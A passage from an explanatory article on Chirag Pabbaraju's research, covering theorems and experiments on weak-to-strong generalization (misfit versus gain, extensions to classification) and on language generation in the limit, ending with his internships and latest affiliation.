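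When they plotted gain against misfit, the two were almost equal. The same was true when they gave the strong model the target features, which makes the task realizable, and when they built both models by adding noise to the target network's weights, with more noise for the weak one. The theorem guarantees only that the gain is at least the misfit, but the final layers here were linear, and Li and Cai proved that the two are exactly equal for linear final layers in the realizable case.

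For molecular prediction, the strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The weak models had two layers and trained for two epochs. They predicted physical properties such as solubility in three datasets, ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop. Charikar and colleagues reported that misfit accurately described the gain here too.

They found largely the same trend on two language datasets. The first contains essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, which the models scored on six criteria such as grammar and vocabulary. On these essays, a 110-million-parameter BERT model learned from smaller versions of BERT. The second contains French reviews of public services, scored from 0 to 4. For these, a 335-million-parameter model learned from eight French-language models.

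### Choosing among weak models

The theorem also suggests a way to choose among several students, each trained by a different weak model. Since each student's error is limited by weak error minus misfit, one can pick the student with the lowest value. Charikar and colleagues tried this with eight weak models on each molecular dataset, averaging the results over three splits of the data.

| Dataset | Lowest weak error − misfit | True error of the student this picks | Best of the eight students | Average of the eight | Student of the largest weak model |
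|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.8969 | 1.0713 | 1.0713 | 1.15 | 1.0713 |
| ESOL | −0.8880 | 1.3914 | 1.3914 | 2.05 | 1.3914 |
| FreeSolv | −0.1588 | 4.9967 | 3.8404 | 6.51 | 4.7828 |

The rule picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picked the fourth best, with an error 30% above the lowest but still below the average. Choosing the largest weak model would have given the same result on the first two datasets and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, so these tests don't show that the rule adds anything beyond model size. The FreeSolv results also varied widely between splits.

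The extra terms in Theorem 2 matter in practice. Weak error minus misfit, the supposed upper limit on the student's error, was negative in five of the 24 cases, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues also concluded from these negative values that the terms matter. The student's error was above the supposed limit in all 24 cases, so misfit always overstated the gain. The excess was at most 0.17 on Lipop but more than 1 for every student on ESOL. The formula was therefore more useful for ranking students than for predicting their errors.

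The rule also needs the weak model's true error, and estimating that requires some correct labels. Anyone who has those labels could use them to test the students directly. Li and Cai later proved that unlabeled data alone is not enough to determine which supervisors a student should trust.

### When the weak and strong models change places

In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues swapped the networks so that the eight-layer one supervised the two-layer one. The labels were now nearly correct, and the student could not match them. The plots were mirror images of the earlier ones, with misfit now measuring how much accuracy the student lost.

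A student that can output only constants shows the same effect. Suppose the correct values are (1, 3) and the supervisor labels both inputs correctly. The student learns 2, so its misfit and true error are both 1, while the supervisor's error is 0. The misfit is the same as in the first row of the earlier table, but here the student is less accurate than its supervisor.

The reversal also happened when Charikar and colleagues made the two-layer network the supervisor again but cut the pretraining data from ten tasks of 2,000 examples to five tasks of 250. With so little data, the two-layer network learned the better representation, and the eight-layer student lost accuracy by learning from it. They concluded that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's representation, and not only to how complex a function it can express.

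This limits what a supervisor could infer from misfit. A supervisor can measure misfit from the two models' predictions, without correct labels. But a large misfit may mean either that the student has avoided its supervisor's mistakes or that it has failed to learn what the supervisor got right. The theorem rules out the second explanation by assuming realizability, which a supervisor can't easily check without correct labels.

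### Limits stated in the paper

Charikar and colleagues named convexity as a limitation of their theorems. To see how much it mattered, they added a nonlinear function after the linear layer, which makes the class nonconvex. The gain still followed the misfit closely with each of the three functions they tried, but the table of constants above shows that this cannot hold for every nonconvex class.

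The paper also covers only numerical predictions, while most of OpenAI's language tasks were classification. Pabbaraju and his coauthors expected the same general relationship to hold for classification, but noted that the kind of disagreement might matter as well as the amount. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the theorem to classification the following year.

The last limitation Charikar and colleagues gave was the small scale of their experiments. Those on artificial data ran on a laptop in under two hours, and those on molecular data took less than six hours on two small graphics processors. The team expected to learn more from much larger experiments on the regression datasets used to train modern AI models.

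## Classification, later tests and language generation, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the misfit result to classification in a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They kept the geometric argument behind Theorem 1 but replaced squared distance with a wider family of error measures.

### From squared loss to cross-entropy

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each label, and its usual training loss is cross-entropy. With two labels, if the correct probability of label 1 is p and the model outputs q, the cross-entropy is

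−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes much more than squared loss does. If label 1 is certain, a model that lowers its probability for that label from 0.1 to 0.01 raises its squared loss only from 0.81 to 0.98, but doubles its cross-entropy from 2.3 to 4.6. The proof of Theorem 1 expands a square, so it doesn't apply to cross-entropy.

Both losses are related to Bregman divergences. Take a strictly convex function ψ, draw its tangent at y, and measure how far ψ lies above that tangent at x:

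D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y).

If ψ(x) = x², the Bregman divergence is (x − y)². If ψ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q), which equals the cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on p. Because the task fixes p, reducing KL(p‖q) reduces cross-entropy by the same amount. Unlike squared distance, a Bregman divergence can depend on the order of its arguments. For example, KL(0.5‖0.9) is 0.51, while KL(0.9‖0.5) is 0.37.

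The proof needs only small changes. As before, t is the correct function, w gives the weak model's labels and s is what the strong model learns. Writing out the definitions gives

D(t, w) = D(t, s) + D(s, w) + (ψ′(s) − ψ′(w))(t − s).

The last term is the rate at which D(s, w) changes as s begins to move toward t. As in the proof of Theorem 1, its average can't be negative, because s is already the best fit to w in a convex class that contains t. Dropping it and converting to cross-entropy leaves

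strong model's cross-entropy ≤ weak model's cross-entropy − average KL(s‖w).

The gain is again at least the misfit, which is now the average of KL(s‖w). Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same inequality in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They also proved a version for n examples and a class that only nearly contains the correct function. The sampling terms in that version shrink as 1/√n, faster than those in the earlier theorem for squared loss.

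### Reversed training and mixed output layers

In this proof the strong model minimizes KL(s‖w), where s is its own output and w is the weak model's. Ordinary training on weak labels minimizes KL(w‖s), which can lead to a different answer. Suppose the weak model gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 on one input and 0.9 on another, equally likely one, and the strong model must output the same probability for both. Ordinary training gives the average, 0.7. Minimizing KL(s‖w) averages the log-odds instead, which gives 0.75.

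If the correct probability is 0.5 for both inputs, the weak model's cross-entropy is 0.949 and the reversed student's is 0.837. The gain is 0.112, which equals the misfit. The ordinary student does better, at 0.780, but if the correct probability were 0.8, the reversed student would do better. The reversed objective comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't always produce the more accurate student.

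Convexity is harder to achieve in classification. A standard output layer computes a weighted sum of features and converts it to a probability with an S-shaped function. Averaging two such layers generally doesn't give a function of the same form, so the class isn't convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore trained k output layers on the same representation and mixed their probabilities, using learned weights that add up to 1.

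A mixture of enough layers can represent any average of functions in the original class, but the number of layers needed can grow with the number of possible inputs. Mulgund and Pabbaraju proved that with only k layers the inequality still holds up to an extra error of order 1/√k, however many inputs there are. The result assumes realizability. It also requires that predicted probabilities not get too close to 0 or 1, which regularization can enforce. With c labels, the extra error is of order √(c/k). Ignoring constants, 100 layers give an extra error of about 0.14 with two labels and 3.2 with a thousand.

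### Tests on text and images

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first repeated the earlier experiment on artificial data, with 2, 10, 50 and 100 labels and k = 100. Gain and misfit were nearly equal, though the match was noisier with 100 labels.

For text, they used four question-answering and sentiment datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity. They trained the smallest GPT-2 model on correct labels for half of the training data, then used it to label the other half for one of three larger GPT-2 models. They trained only the output layers. Every larger model had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss. Accuracy never fell with student size on three of the four datasets, although the theorem covers only loss. They left out a fifth dataset, for reward modeling, because OpenAI's results on it were extremely noisy.

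In the image experiments, AlexNet (2012) supervised two newer models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A larger misfit again went with lower loss and higher accuracy.

On this real data, however, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although under the theorem the gain should be at least the misfit, up to the extra error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju said one significant reason was that realizability failed, since the strong models had a substantial test loss even when trained on correct labels. They then replaced the correct labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the best strong model trained on correct labels. This made the target realizable by construction, and the misfit matched the gain much more closely. But a supervisor without correct labels can't make this substitution, and the closer match doesn't show that misfit predicts improvement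 on the original task.

The difference between misfit and gain also shrank as k rose from 1 to 100 on every dataset except ImageNet. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspected that ImageNet's 1,000 labels made the extra error too large for the trend to show.

### Removing the convexity assumption

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended the misfit result to classes that need not be convex or contain the correct function. Their inequality concerns averages over many possible training runs, and it has an explicit residual:

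student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual.

Training on different data would produce different teachers, and several of them could lead to the same student. The "posterior mean" teacher is the average prediction of those teachers. For squared loss, the residual is twice the product of the square root of the student's error and the root-mean-square distance between the student and this average. The residual is zero if the student matches the average exactly, and the gain then equals the misfit. The inequality therefore guarantees an improvement only when the student is close enough to the average for the residual to be smaller than the misfit.

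Xu and colleagues proved that this happens in a regression example where the teacher's weights vary randomly around fixed values. As the student becomes very wide, the residual goes to zero but the misfit doesn't. The student averages out mistakes that differ between teachers but can't remove those that all the teachers share, which is a serious limit if human supervisors make the same mistakes.

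They also compared ordinary and reversed cross-entropy on two reward-modeling datasets, finetuning whole models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families. On the helpfulness data, the reversed loss gave higher accuracy for all six pairs of models, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. On the harmlessness data, it gave higher accuracy for only one of six. Losses that combined both directions gave the best or joint-best result in all twelve cases.

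### Equal misfit, opposite gains

Li and Cai showed in November 2026 how misleading misfit can be without realizability. In their setting, a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student can represent. When the student fits the best linear combination of some fixed features, the exact relationship under squared loss is

gain = misfit − 2E[t(w − s)].

The last term measures how much of what the student failed to learn from its supervisor was correct. Realizability makes it zero.

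Their example uses three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth 1 or −1. The student can represent combinations of u and z but not v. Its supervisor outputs 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z. The misfit is the average of v², which is 1. The table compares two possible targets.

| | Target is u/2 + v | Target is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's true error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's true error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
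| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |

For the first target, v is something the supervisor gets right and the student loses, while for the second it is a mistake that the student removes. The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student are the same for both targets, so no amount of unlabeled data can show which target is the true one.

This limits the use of misfit as evidence of improvement, but correct labels can show whether there was any. In one set of simulations, Li and Cai counted the labels needed to determine whether each gain was positive or negative, with a 10% chance of making any mistake. When the missing information about each gain was independent, the number rose from 175 labels with 2 supervisors to 749 with 256.

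### Improvement through early stopping

A student can also surpass its teacher when the misfit theorem does not guarantee a gain. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) studies a very wide student that can reproduce its teacher exactly. If this student trains to the end, it copies every mistake, so the misfit and the gain are both zero.

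The student learns some components of the teacher's function faster than others. After training time T, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψT) of a component whose learning rate is ψ. Suppose the correct function lies in a component with ψ = 1 and the teacher's mistakes lie in one with ψ = 0.01. At T = 10, the student has learned more than 99.99% of the first component but less than 10% of the second. If training stops then, the squared error from those mistakes is about 99% lower for the student than for the teacher.

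When the target has unit size, the student's error is at best on the order of the square of the teacher's, so a teacher error of 0.01 could fall to around 0.0001. Oliveira and Paquette proved this for the formulas they use to approximate the two errors. For ReLU networks, the result depends on an unproved assumption that these formulas match the actual networks, though simulations agreed closely with the formulas. The student may improve less on targets with several components, because each component can require a different stopping time. This work supplements the misfit theorem, which assumes that the student finds the best fit to the weak labels.

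### Generating a language without identifying it

Pabbaraju's other main topic in these years was language generation in the limit, a model of learning from correct examples alone that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. A language here is any infinite set of strings, and the learner knows a list of possible languages. An adversary secretly picks a language from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, eventually including every string. After each string, the learner outputs one of its own and gets no feedback. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a string in the chosen language that the adversary has not yet revealed.

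In a problem Gold posed in 1967, the learner must eventually name the language. This is impossible even for some simple lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list, including infinite ones.

A family of sets of integers shows the difference. It contains the set of all integers and, for every integer i, the set Lᵢ of all integers from −i upward. Any finite group of examples fits infinitely many of these sets, and no learner can always identify the right one. But a learner can always generate a new, valid integer by adding one to the largest so far.

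*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) strengthened the general result. The Kleinberg–Mullainathan method can take arbitrarily long to succeed if the adversary presents the examples in an unhelpful order. In Charikar and Pabbaraju's method, the number of distinct examples needed depends on the target language and the list of languages, but not on the order of the examples. At step n, the method goes through the first n languages and skips any that conflict with the examples. It keeps a running intersection of the others, leaving out any language that would make the intersection finite, and outputs a new string from that intersection. After enough examples, the target is always among the languages it keeps, so the output is valid. Li, Raman and Tewari independently obtained a similar result.

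This method requires knowing whether an intersection is infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that no method can give the same guarantee if it can only check whether a particular string belongs to a particular language, even with just two languages.

### Validity and breadth

The simple rule for integers never makes a mistake, but it never outputs anything below the first example. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method has a similar weakness, because it may generate from smaller and smaller parts of the language. They asked whether this loss of breadth is unavoidable.

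Charikar and Pabbaraju proved that it sometimes is, in the version of the paper that appeared at COLT 2025, a learning theory conference. They defined exhaustive generation, in which the learner must eventually be able to stop reading examples and continue generating without them. From then on, it may output only finitely many invalid strings, and the examples it has read, its earlier outputs and its new outputs must together cover the whole language.

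No method can do this for the family of integer sets. The adversary begins by listing L₀ as 0, 1, 2 and so on. If L₀ is the target, the learner must eventually be ready to generate only finitely many negative numbers. The adversary then reveals −1 and lists L₁ until the learner is ready to generate only finitely many numbers below −1. It continues with −2, −3 and so on. The complete sequence lists every integer, so the target could be the set of all integers. But at infinitely many points, the learner would have missed infinitely many negative numbers if it had stopped reading there.

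Exhaustive generation is easier than identification. Suppose the family contains the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. No learner can always identify the target, because an integer that seems to be missing may appear later. But a learner that outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on covers any target with at most one mistake. Charikar and Pabbaraju characterized the families that allow exhaustive generation. Each language L in the family must contain a finite set of strings such that any proper subset of L that is in the family and contains those strings lacks only finitely many of L's strings. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, independently gave a similar characterization.

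Charikar and Pabbaraju presented their impossibility result as further evidence that language models with desirable properties must hallucinate. The proof concerns an infinite family of languages and an adversary who adapts the examples to the learner. It gives no estimate of how often a model trained on ordinary text will hallucinate.

Other researchers have looked for a compromise by requiring the learner to cover only a fraction of the language. In *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory*, Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues (2026) found the largest fraction that a learner with no memory of past examples can guarantee infinitely often for a finite list of languages. With five languages, that fraction is one sixth. Letting the learner store one example of its choice raises the guarantee to at least one third.

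Pabbaraju also co-wrote *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* with Charikar and Ambuj Tewari, and *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* with Mikael Møller Høgsgaard. *Pareto-optimal Non-uniform Language Generation* (2025), co-written with Charikar, is about methods that can't succeed sooner for one language without taking longer for another.

### Generation with limited memory

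*Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, June 2026) measures how much memory a learner needs. It considers languages that can be recognized by a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. If the automaton has at most s states and the alphabet has k symbols, there are only finitely many such languages, and a learner with enough memory can identify the target language exactly.

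The known method orders the automata so that smaller languages come before larger ones, and outputs the first that fits every example so far. Flammarion and colleagues showed that the learner needs to remember only the short examples, but there can still be exponentially many. Their alternative checks only the latest example and moves further along the list when its current guess fails. It uses a different order, which it recomputes as needed, so its memory grows only polynomially with s and k.

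The learner eventually settles on a language that contains no invalid strings and lacks only target strings of length 2s − 2 or less, where s is the number of states. With ten states and two symbols, it may miss strings of up to 18 symbols, at most about 524,000 of them, but it includes every longer string in the target language.

A learner with polynomial memory can't do much better. For any ε above zero, a learner that misses at most k^((1−ε)s) strings needs k^(Ω(εs)) bits of memory, which is exponential in s. The proof shows that a learner with less memory would let a receiver recover any chosen symbol of a long message from fewer bits than that task requires. So polynomial memory is enough to generate almost all of the language but not to identify it exactly, which takes exponential memory.

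### Internships and latest position

Pabbaraju's web page lists an internship with Avrim Blum at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) in summer 2024. Blum, Steve Hanneke, Pabbaraju and Donya Saless published *Proofs as Explanations*, a paper on short certificates for reliable predictions, at COLT 2025. In summer 2025 Pabbaraju worked with Pranjal Awasthi as a student researcher at Google Research.

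Pabbaraju's latest confirmed affiliation is Stanford University, listed on the June 2026 paper with Flammarion and colleagues. There is no confirmed record of a completed thesis, graduation or later post.
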